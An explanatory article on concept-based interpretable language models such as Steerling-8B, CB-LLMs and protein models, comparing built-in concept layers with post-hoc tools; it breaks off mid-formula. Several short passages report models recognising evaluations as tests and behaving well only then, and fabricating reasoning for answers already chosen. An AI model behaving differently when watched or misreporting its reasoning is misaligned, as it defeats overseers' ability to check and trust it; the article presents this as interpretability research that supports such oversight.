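# Concept-based interpretable language models: how they are built, searched, steered and tested

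## What a concept-based language model is

A concept-based language model is a language model whose predictions pass through a layer of variables with human-readable labels, such as "investing" or "formal tone". (A language model is a program that continues or completes text; AI chatbots run on one.) A person can look up which concepts raised the score of a word the model wrote, then change a concept's value and see what the model writes instead. Ordinary language models lack such a layer, so people have to reconstruct the reasons for their output from unlabelled numbers.

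*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) documents Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. It defines a concept as a variable inside the model paired with a plain-language description of what the variable stands for. The description may name a broad topic (politics), a narrow one (ranked-choice ballot counting) or a manner of writing (sarcasm). Each counts as a concept if a person who knows the subject can tell whether a passage contains it.

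### From text to a prediction

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Steerling-8B's vocabulary has 100,281 tokens, according to the software page for Guide Labs' *Steerling*. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers (32 in Steerling-8B). Each layer updates the list at every position using information from other positions, so the list for "bank" comes out differently in "river bank" and "bank loan". The list that leaves the last layer is the hidden state, which is 4,096 numbers long in Steerling-8B.

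The output head then converts the hidden state into scores. It is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state by that token's row, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is the token's logit:

$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $W_y$ is the row for token $y$. Suppose the text so far is "She paid the cheque in at the" and the hidden state has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5). If the row for "bank" is (1, 0, 2), its logit is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If the row for "beach" is (0, 1, 2), its logit is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. If these two tokens were the whole vocabulary, "bank" would get a probability of about 95 percent.

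Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means it fills in blanks in the text, whereas most language models score only the next token. It works through the text in blocks of 64 tokens and scores the candidates for each blank in the way just described.

### Why the numbers are hard to read

Even in the toy example, the third number raises the scores of both "bank" and "beach". Ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so it doesn't push a model to reserve each number for one idea. The model also has too few numbers to do so. Steerling-8B uses 134,928 concepts, about 33 for every number in its hidden state. An ordinary model that tracks anywhere near as many ideas has to store them as overlapping patterns, with each number contributing to many ideas. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues,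 2026) describes hidden states, as raw numbers, as "opaque to a human reader".

Neurons, the small computing units inside each layer, now look easier to interpret than researchers have long thought. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) gives the usual account, that a single neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. But *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are sparse and predictable, and that concise descriptions fit them. This finding is about units within the layers, though, and doesn't give a meaning to each of the 4,096 numbers that reach the output head.

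The common alternative is to look for concepts in patterns across many numbers. This approach treats a concept as a direction, a fixed pattern that the model adds to its hidden states in larger or smaller amounts. It works often enough to be useful, but an ordinary model doesn't have to represent concepts this way. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single pattern that steered a model towards four different tasks depending only on how strongly he added it. He also trained pairs of patterns where each pattern steered the model towards one task, but adding both steered it towards an unrelated task.

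### Explaining a finished model, or building one to be explained

Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to explain a model that was not trained to be explainable. One tool is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept, such as sport, in the model's hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about sport, but Madsen and colleagues point out that the model may not use that information when it predicts. Another tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites hidden states as a few active features, which people then label. Madsen and colleagues cite Korznikov and others, who found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different features, and that random baselines do as well as trained autoencoders on some of the standard tests.

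In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) likens post-hoc interpretation to reading tea leaves. He shows that fifteen methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still produce plausible highlights when the network's last layer holds random numbers. Adebayo is co-founder and chief executive of Guide Labs, which sells the built-in alternative, and his verdict is harsher than the evidence supports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe hidden states in words and another to rebuild the states from those descriptions. During a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without saying so in its output, and the team supported this finding with independent methods. Unlike a built-in layer, post-hoc tools also work on existing models.

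With a built-in concept layer, developers choose the labels first and then train the model to predict through the labelled variables. An explanation in terms of those variables describes a step the model actually took. The formal guarantees cover only that step, and Madsen and colleagues explicitly make no guarantee about the model as a whole.

### The original concept bottleneck

The design comes from image classification. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named it, but *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the idea to 2009 classifiers that used listed attributes. Neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the image soon outperformed those early systems, and predicting concepts first got a reputation for reducing accuracy.

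Koh and colleagues' main example is a knee X-ray. The task is to grade arthritis on a four-level scale from 0 to 3. Their model first predicts ten values that radiologists themselves use for grading, among them the narrowing of the joint space and the presence of bone spurs. A second network computes the grade from those ten values and has no access to the picture. If $g$ is the step from X-ray to concepts and $f$ the step from concepts to grade, the prediction is

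$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Training needs X-rays for which radiologists have recorded both the grade $y$ and the ten concept values $c$. It also needs two losses (a loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and training lowers it). The concept loss $L_C$ compares the predicted concept values with the recorded ones, and the task loss $L_Y$ compares the grades. When both steps train together, the quantity to minimise for each X-ray is

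$$L_Y\big(f(g(x));\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x);\, c_j\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the labels count.

The picture affects the grade only through the ten values, so a person can overwrite one of them and recompute the grade. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set that value to zero. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in the values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. No doctor worked with the model in this test, so it shows how the model responds to accurate corrections, but not how accurate a busy radiologist's corrections would be.

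The corrections work only while the variables keep their meaning. When Koh and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the X-rays, the concept values matched their labels less closely, and replacing them with the true values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. A model can therefore have a bottleneck of ten labelled variables and still use them for something else.

With a sensible $\lambda$, the bottleneck reduced accuracy little or not at all. On the X-rays, the jointly trained model had an error of 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On a second task, identifying 200 bird species through 112 attributes such as wing colour, it got 19.9 percent of the photographs wrong, against 17.5 percent for an ordinary network.

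In the original design, the bird model ended in a linear step, a weighted sum of concepts, but the knee model ended in a small three-layer network. Madsen and colleagues describe the design as ending in a linear step, which is true only of the bird model. When Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's network with a linear step, corrections helped less, and they could not say why. The output head of a language model is also a linear step.

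### Why text needs a second channel

Ten concepts can be enough to choose among four grades, but a language model has to choose among some 100,000 tokens at every position. In the sentence "The council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close the library," the concepts "local politics" and "formal tone" make some words more likely than others, but they don't determine the 7, the Tuesday or the word order. If every prediction had to pass through a short list of concepts, the model would lose whatever the list left out.

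Koh and colleagues considered an easy remedy for incomplete concept lists, a side channel that runs directly from input to output. But they noted that this channel may also carry information about a concept that a person has just corrected, which could interfere with the correction's effect.

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, met this problem in models that produce images. Hair colour, eye colour and skin tone do not add up to a face, and they thought it unrealistic to expect any predefined list to be complete. In their design each concept has two vectors (lists of numbers), $w^+$ for "present" and $w^-$ for "absent". The model estimates the probability $\hat{c}$ that the concept is present and mixes the two:

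$$w = \hat{c}\,w^+ + (1-\hat{c})\,w^-$$

A user can put a smile on a face by setting $\hat{c}$ for "smiling" to 1. The rest of the generator receives the labelled concepts together with one unlabelled vector, which can carry the shape of the jaw, the background and anything else the labels don't cover.

A third loss addresses the drawback that Koh and colleagues had seen. It penalises overlap between the unlabelled vector and each concept's vector, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. This makes the unlabelled vector less likely to duplicate a concept such as "smiling", but doesn't rule it out, because two vectors at right angles can still both contain clues to the same fact. Ismail and colleagues list such concept leakage, where a variable carries information that its label doesn't mention, among the limitations of their method.

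The test of control was to generate images that lacked an attribute, switch the concept on, and have a classifier check whether the attribute had appeared. For one type of image generator and eight facial attributes, this succeeded 25.6 percent of the time. The success rate fell to 19.9 percent without the overlap penalty and to 16.5 percent without the unlabelled vector. Removing the unlabelled vector also made the images much worse. Their FID, a standard image-quality score where lower is better, was 44.1, compared with 8.2 to 9.3 for the complete models in the paper. So at least in this experiment, the unlabelled vector did not weaken control over the labelled concepts. Control was still poor, since about three in four attempts failed, but the better of the two standard methods for the same type of generator succeeded only 9.2 percent of the time.

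Ismail and colleagues needed concept labels for their training images, and they tested their method only on images. They wrote that it was not even clear what the concepts should be for text. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) raised the further objection that training a generator from scratch is expensive, and instead added the bottleneck to existing generators.

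### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs took the expensive approach with text in Steerling-8B, which it released on 23 February 2026. Both Adebayo and Ismail worked on the model. It has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens of text, according to Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026). A concept layer between the last layer and the output head rewrites each hidden state as a sum that draws on 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 discovered concepts. Guide Labs fixed the labels of the named concepts before training, while the model forms the discovered concepts without labels and people name them afterwards. A residual holds whatever these concepts leave over. The discovered concepts replace Ismail and colleagues' single unlabelled vector, and because they are separate variables, a person can examine them one at a time. Anyone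 can download the weights (the trained parameters), which Guide Labs provides for research and evaluation.

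## What the design is meant to guarantee

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B so that a person can ask which parts of the prompt mattered to any passage it writes, which concepts drove the passage, and which training texts resemble it. In an example from the company's technical report, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises against it. For one passage of the answer, the concepts that contributed most were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets", and the most similar training texts were also about investing.

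### Turning the questions into calculations

An attribution is a calculation that assigns shares of an output to prompt tokens, concepts or training texts. For the prompt, it compares a word's logit with and without a given token:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $x_{\setminus i}$ is the same prompt with token $i$ blanked out, and $\ell_y$ is the logit of the word $y$. If the logit of "risk" is 5 with the full prompt and 3.8 without "stock", then "stock" scores 1.2. (In practice Steerling-8B estimates the score from gradients, which measure how the logit responds to small changes.)

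For the ideas, the logit splits into a contribution $\phi_c(y)$ from each concept $c$ and a contribution $\rho(y)$ from the residual:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

The logit of 5 might consist of 1.5 from "Risk and Danger", 3 from other concepts and 0.5 from the residual.

The question about training texts is only which ones the model represents as similar to its output, because estimating which ones caused the output would take too much computation at this scale. Guide Labs considers the similarity meaningful if it reflects the model's own way of representing text, which is automatically true when the same network makes the predictions and encodes the training texts. In Steerling-8B, however, a different model encoded the training texts, and a small network translates Steerling-8B's hidden states into that model's format. The similarity ranking therefore depends partly on the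 other model and on the translation. Adebayo claims more than the technical report supports when he writes that Guide Labs can trace "which specific training documents drove" an output.

### Five conditions for a faithful answer

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models whose attributions meet five conditions. Two of them, agreement and validity, concern interventions, which are changes made to the input or the model's internal values to see what happens.

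Nativeness requires that the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output. A probe fails this test because the model does not use the probe's output in its computation. Steerling-8B's concepts pass because they are terms in the sum that the output head takes as input, but the case is not clear-cut. The residual is whatever the concepts leave over, so the two always add up to the original hidden state. If nobody edits a concept, Steerling-8B would therefore write the same text with its concept layer removed. It differs from a model with an autoencoder attached afterwards in how it was trained. Guide Labs randomly dropped parts of the residual and often replaced the model's concept predictions with the correct labels, which pushed the output head to rely on the concepts.

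Under agreement, the attribution must predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. If $\widehat{\Delta \ell}_y$ is the predicted change in the logit and $\Delta \ell_y$ the observed change, then for some set tolerance $\xi$

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell}_y| \le \xi$$

Explanations based on gradients can badly mispredict the effect of removing a word. Suppose the logit of "risk" rises by 4 as the word "stock" goes from blank to half strength, and then stays flat. At full strength the gradient is zero, which implies that removing "stock" will change nothing, but removing it lowers the logit by 4. In the concept layer, the prediction can be exact. If "Risk and Danger" contributes 1.5 to a logit, deleting that contribution and holding everything else fixed lowers the logit by exactly 1.5, because the output head is linear.

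This exactness applies only to the logits at one position. It doesn't extend to the text that follows, because each new token changes the input for the next. It also applies only to edits made in the concept layer. Guide Labs' steering method also adds a concept's pattern to the hidden states in earlier layers, and the effect of those additions passes through steps that are not simple sums.

The third condition, validity, rules out interventions that create situations absent from the model's training. An ordinary language model isn't trained on blanks, so if a researcher replaces "stock" with zeros, the change in the output may only reflect the unusual input. Steerling-8B avoids this problem because it was trained to fill in blanks. For concepts, validity means keeping an edit within the concept's normal range of values. Setting "Risk and Danger" to ten times its highest value would still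 change the logits by a predictable amount, but the resulting text would reveal little about how the model normally uses the concept.

Guide Labs also requires each label to describe what its variable encodes, a condition it calls interpretation, because a contribution can be exactly right even when its label is wrong. In its example of a failure, a "sports" variable also carries hidden information about gender (concept leakage). No equation rules this out. One indirect check is to list the tokens whose logits a concept raises most and have an LLM rate how well they match the label, though a hidden gender signal might not show up in such a list. Steerling-8B's named concepts averaged 3.77 on this check's scale of 1 to 5.

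Finally, coverage requires the concepts to account for at least a set share of the prediction. If a logit of 5 consists of 0.1 from concepts and 4.9 from the residual, the split is exact but the concepts explain almost nothing. Guide Labs adds up the absolute contributions of the named concepts as a group, the discovered concepts as a group and the residual, and measures coverage as the two concept groups' share of that total. For Steerling-8B, coverage averages 87.6 percent. This figure includes the discovered concepts, so it is not the share that comes from concepts labelled before training.

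Only agreement follows from the equations alone, and only for edits inside the concept layer. The other conditions depend at least partly on how training went. Interpretation and coverage are matters of degree and must be measured in each trained model.

### What stays unexplained

Guide Labs calls inherent interpretability "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries". Steerling-8B's 32 layers run before the concept layer, and none of the five conditions makes their computations readable. If the model completes "17 + 25 =" with "42", the concept layer might show that a concept for arithmetic raised the score of "42". It would not show whether the layers calculated the answer or recalled it, or how they did so. In the savings example, the concept layer shows that "Risk and Danger" contributed to the passage, but not why the layers activated that concept.

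This matters most for questions about reasoning, because a concept close to the output may describe what the model is about to write better than it describes how the model arrived at it.

### The case against explaining finished models

The argument for building interpretable models is older than Steerling-8B. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining opaque models in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should design interpretable models instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that for such decisions people should aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the opaque one, and that most never try. The argument is strongest where interpretable and opaque models are equally accurate. Steerling-8B is far weaker than the best language models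 of 2026, so a user who insists on a built-in concept layer currently gives up a lot of ability.

Guide Labs argues more specifically that nothing in ordinary training makes a model organise its hidden states in the way that post-hoc tools rely on. Probes can detect concepts that the model never uses. In some studies that Guide Labs cites, they accurately recovered information from randomised embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words). Better controls remove some of these false findings but don't show that the model uses what the probe detects.

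Sparse autoencoders have a different weakness, because the features they learn depend on the random numbers they start from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only those numbers. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent of them. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a researcher who trains one autoencoder will miss interpretable features that another would have found. Guide Labs credits this finding to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), but that paper only cites Paulo and Belrose's result.

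Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. In the most successful variant, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction throughout training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well short descriptions fitted their features, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. When the random directions stayed completely fixed, however, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the autoencoders reconstructed hidden states much less accurately. Guide Labs therefore overstates the result when it writes that random autoencoders match trained ones.

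Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, even though these autoencoders accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. The fourth type recovered 43 percent. The team presents its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and says they are not a verdict against the method.

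Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is easy to read but unreliable as an explanation of the answer. In one kind of test, researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a result by Chen and others that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20 percent of the time. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. A concept layer wouldn't show whether the reasoning is faithful, because it attributes the written words to concepts without checking whether the reasoning led to the answer.

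### Many equally good models

Guide Labs considers one problem deeper than any fault in a particular tool. Training can produce many models that predict equally well but work differently inside. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If $L(\theta)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ and $L^*$ is the lowest achievable loss, the set contains every model within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

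$$R_\varepsilon = \{\theta : L(\theta) \le L^* + \varepsilon\}$$

Two models in the set can have contradictory explanations. Guide Labs cites work by Brunet and others in which two models had nearly the same accuracy, but the same feature counted in favour of a prediction in one and against it in the other. So even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model that one training run happened to produce.

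Guide Labs fixes the form of the explanation in advance. Every training run uses the same list of named concepts, the same way of splitting a logit and the same blank to stand for a missing word. Explanations from different runs can therefore be compared, though they may still disagree. For example, two models might both give "court" a logit of 3, with one drawing 2 from "law" and 1 from "politics", and the other drawing 1 from "law" and 2 from "politics". Both splits would be exact. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines a Rashomon set for concept bottleneck models and describes a way to find accurate models in it that use different decision logic, so a fixed concept list leaves room for disagreement.

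The discovered concepts, which make up three quarters of Steerling-8B's concepts, are even less constrained because nothing fixes their meaning before training. A second training run might well discover different ones, for much the same reason that autoencoders learn different features from run to run.

How much the Rashomon problem matters depends on what someone wants to know. A scientist who wants to learn which features predict a disease should worry if equally good models disagree. An auditor deciding whether a company may release a particular model needs a faithful account of that model, and it matters little that another training run would have produced a different model.

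### What post-hoc methods have achieved

The instability of autoencoders now looks less damaging than it did in 2025. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. The average feature came back in about 75 percent of the other runs. Removing some of the features that almost always came back harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Although the individual unstable features differed between runs, as a group they covered much the same region of the hidden states each time.

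A researcher can therefore train several autoencoders and trust mainly the features that recur. It is less clear how well this works for larger models, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an autoencoder can function well without reproducible features. Autoencoders are still used, and a contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool.

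Newer methods address the complaint that post-hoc tools find information the model doesn't use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures the average causal effect of internal patterns on later outputs across many contexts. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) likewise reports that representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 causally influence what the model writes. Both methods test for effects on the output, which is the main requirement for agreement, but neither offers a guarantee by construction.

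Researchers have also used post-hoc tools to find problems that the output alone would have hidden. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it already had. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is another example. All three Claude models are far more capable than Steerling-8B, and the findings concern reasoning and intentions, about which a list of topics near the output might reveal little.

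Post-hoc tools also take less computing power and data to build, and they do not require retraining the model they explain. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, using 500 million tokens of text. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 2,700 times as much text. *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model. Researchers can also train a new probe whenever a new question comes up, whereas Guide Labs had to choose its named concepts before training began.

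Post-hoc tools and concept layers can work together. A post-hoc tool could study the 32 layers that Steerling-8B's concept layer leaves unexplained. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) already uses one kind of explanation to check another, by comparing what a model's layers represent with the reasoning it writes.

### Designing concepts instead of finding them

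*From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) classifies both approaches under one scheme, which sorts methods by where their concepts come from (the model itself or an outside source) and when the concepts enter (in the training objective, in the architecture, during text generation, or after training). Steerling-8B's named concepts come from outside and enter through the architecture, while its discovered concepts come from the model.

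Shani favours designing concepts into models. Post-hoc methods, in Shani's view, require no change to the architecture but offer the weakest assurance that the concepts they find are really there. Concepts built into the architecture are easier to locate and edit, but they require a more invasive change to the model. Shani's position paper reports no experiments of its own, and it acknowledges that designed concepts leave some problems unsolved. A developer who settles on a concept list too early may force a model to merge distinctions it would otherwise have learned. Having separate variables for "law" and "politics" also doesn't ensure that the model combines them systematically when a text involves both.

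A labelled variable does not prove that the model represents the concept, since the variable may only correlate with it. One possible test is to retrain the model from a different random start and see whether the concept keeps its role. Researchers have mostly applied such tests to post-hoc methods, and Shani lists extending them to concept bottlenecks as an open problem. No shared benchmark compares designed concepts with found ones, so the case for Steerling-8B over an autoencoder on an ordinary model still relies on separate tests that measure different things.

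## Other concept-based language models and how they differ

Steerling-8B learned its named concepts while it learned language, which required a full training run and a huge amount of labelled text. Other teams have found ways to reduce the training or the labelling. A group at the University of California San Diego added named concepts to models that were already trained. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech worked with proteins, for which software can compute many of the labels. A Stanford group used no labels and let its model form several meanings for each word. Some designs from 2025 and 2026 use concepts mainly to help a model learn faster.

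### Converting a model that classifies text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, turn an ordinary language model into one with a concept layer, which they call a CB-LLM. One version sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews. Building it takes five steps:

1. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class. For negative reviews these include "Overpriced" and "Unappetizing food".
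2. A sentence embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, scores how similar each training text is to each concept's name.
3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative, or if ChatGPT proposed the concept for a different class from the one the text belongs to.
4. The language model and a new layer, with one neuron per concept, learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
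5. A linear layer learns to compute the class from the concept neurons. A penalty keeps most of its weights near zero, so that each class depends on only a few concepts.

If $S_i(x)$ is the similarity score of text $x$ for concept $i$, the corrected score is

$$S'_i(x) = \begin{cases} S_i(x) & \text{if } S_i(x) > 0 \text{ and concept } i \text{ belongs to the class of } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

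The team tested the method on film reviews, Yelp reviews, news stories and encyclopedia entries, with between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset. CB-LLMs built on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, classified 94.1, 98.1, 94.5 and 99.3 percent of the texts correctly, in that order, compared with 94.6, 97.8, 95.1 and 99.2 percent for RoBERTa without a concept layer. The scoring in step 2 took under two hours for the largest datasets, which have 560,000 training texts each, whereas Llama 3 8B took more than eight hours to label 1,000 of those texts.

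Human raters scored how well each neuron's name fitted the texts that activated it most, on a scale of 1 to 5. The CB-LLMs averaged 4.12, against 2.75 for a baseline that used Llama 3's labels, although the two tied on film reviews. Sun and colleagues also deleted the "Overpriced" neuron from the Yelp model, which changed its predictions for 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79 percent of these reviews as complaining about the price.

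The correction in step 3 is the weak point because it adjusts the concept labels to match each text's class. Suppose a negative review praises the lobster. Its target for "Amazing flavors" is zero, since ChatGPT proposed that concept for positive reviews. The neuron may therefore learn to detect positive reviews in general as well as praise for the food. It still detects some praise in negative reviews, since "Amazing flavors" responded to one that praised the food. But without the correction the accuracies were only 90.1, 93.1, 90.1 and 98.3 percent, so some of the final accuracy may come from concept neurons that act as proxies for the class.

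### Converting a model that writes text

For text generation, Sun and colleagues start from Llama 3 8B and place unlabelled neurons beside the concept neurons, for the same reason that Ismail's image generators needed an unlabelled vector. Both groups read the same hidden state, and a linear output head combines them. The logit of token $y$ is then

$$\ell_y = \sum_k a_k W_{ky} + \sum_m u_m V_{my}$$

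where $a_k$ is the activation of concept neuron $k$, $u_m$ is the activation of unlabelled neuron $m$, and $W$ and $V$ are the weights of the output head. (A constant term is left out here.)

The unlabelled neurons could also carry concept information, which would weaken the effect of editing a concept neuron. Koh and colleagues warned of such side channels. To prevent this, the team uses adversarial training, in which two parts of a system are trained toward opposing goals. They train a small linear classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled neurons alone, while training those neurons to make the classifier's predictions spread evenly over all the concepts. The classifier isn't needed after training.

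The concepts in these tests were the classes of the four datasets. To steer a model, the team set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to zero, then had the model write 100 tokens without a prompt. A classifier checked whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The team also measured perplexity, which here reflects how poorly the original Llama 3 8B predicts the text. Lower values usually mean more fluent text.

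| Dataset | Concepts | Detection accuracy: CB-LLM / ordinary model | Steering success: with / without adversarial training | Perplexity: CB-LLM / ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 96.4% / 96.9% | 82% / 57% | 116.2 / 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.6% / 98.5% | 95% / 69% | 13.0 / 6.6 |
| News | 4 | 94.4% / 94.9% | 85% / 52% | 18.3 / 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 99.2% / 99.2% | 76% / 21% | 37.6 / 41.5 |

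Adversarial training greatly improved steering. The models without it detected concepts just as well, so accurate detection does not prove that a concept neuron controls the output. Sun and colleagues consider the perplexities similar to the ordinary model's because text that lacks fluency can reach about 500. That judgment is generous for the Yelp reviews, where perplexity doubled.

In a further test, the team built a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two of them detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and the other two make the reply harmless or toxic. Detection was 99.96 percent accurate, and steering succeeded 91 percent of the time. A user who can edit the neurons can also make the replies toxic.

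The generation models use at most 14 concepts, so almost everything about a text is left to the unlabelled neurons. An explanation can show that "sport" raised the score of "goal", but not why the model chose one sentence about football over another. The automatic scoring from the classification version could supply longer concept lists, but the team did not test this for generation. The adversarial classifier is linear, so the unlabelled neurons may still hold concept information in a form it can't detect.

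### Proteins, where many concepts can be computed

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, so a language model can learn from proteins much as it does from text. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach of Ismail's earlier image generators to these sequences. Its model, CB-pLM, has one neuron for each of 718 properties. The team trained versions with 24 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters from scratch.

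CB-pLM is a masked model: like Steerling-8B, it learns by filling in blanks, in this case a quarter of the amino acids in a sequence. An extra token at the start of the sequence summarises the whole protein. From this summary, the model estimates a value $\hat{c}_i$ for each property and multiplies it by a learned vector $e_i$:

$$z_i = \hat{c}_i\, e_i$$

A second network produces an unlabelled vector for each position in the chain. A linear output head combines this vector with all the $z_i$ to predict the missing amino acid. Training uses the same three kinds of loss as the image generators, including the overlap penalty. Each property has one value for the whole protein, whereas Steerling-8B computes its concepts separately at every position in a text.

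To test control, the team chose 14 properties that software can calculate from a sequence, such as molecular weight. They hid 5 percent of a protein's amino acids, raised or lowered one property in the model, and had the model fill in the hidden ones. The comparison models took the desired properties as extra input, which they could learn to ignore. CB-pLM changed the target property about three times as much as they did, and nearly always in the right direction. When the team asked for changes in both electric charge and hydropathy (how strongly a protein repels water), 94 percent of the new proteins moved the right way on both, compared with about 25 percent expected by chance.

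Some of this advantage may come from how CB-pLM chose which amino acids to hide. It hid those with the most influence on the target property, which doubled its control compared with choosing at random. One of the two comparison models chose at random, but the other also chose by influence, so this method doesn't explain the whole gap.

In a more realistic test, Ismail and colleagues redesigned siltuximab, an approved antibody drug with a large water-repelling patch that may make it less soluble. With at most five changes to the sequence, CB-pLM lowered hydropathy more than every other method except LaMBO-2, a model built to optimise a chosen property. They evaluated the designs by computer and did not report making the proteins in a laboratory.

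Proteins suit this method because databases already list what many proteins do and which organisms they come from, and software can calculate their physical properties exactly. The same software can check whether an intervention worked, whereas testing a concept such as sarcasm requires a human or another model to judge the text. The vocabulary also has only 33 tokens, so an expert can read the output head's weights directly. For electric charge, the weights were negative for acidic amino acids and positive for basic ones, as chemistry predicts. The weights can also reveal faults. When the team deliberately trained a model with badly scaled values for aromaticity (the share of amino acids with a certain ring structure), the weights for that property were close to zero, which correctly predicted that changing the property would have no effect.

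CB-pLM did not consistently predict worse than models without a concept layer. On 10,000 antibody sequences, the 150-million-parameter CB-pLM had a perplexity of 3.20, compared with 2.97 for LBSTER and 4.84 for ESM2, two models of similar size without concepts. At 24 million parameters, CB-pLM scored 4.29 and LBSTER 8.20. But these models differ in more than the concept layer, so the figures don't isolate its effect. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that CB-pLM, like the image generators, needs labelled data and risks concept leakage.

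### Several meanings for each word

*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a model, the Backpack, that gives every token in its vocabulary 16 sense vectors, which stay the same wherever the token appears. The model uses no concept list or labels. For "science", one sense vector favours words such as "fiction", another favours "replication", and a third "experiments".

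To predict the next token, a Backpack adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \sum_{s=1}^{16} \alpha_{sij}\, C(x_j)_s$$

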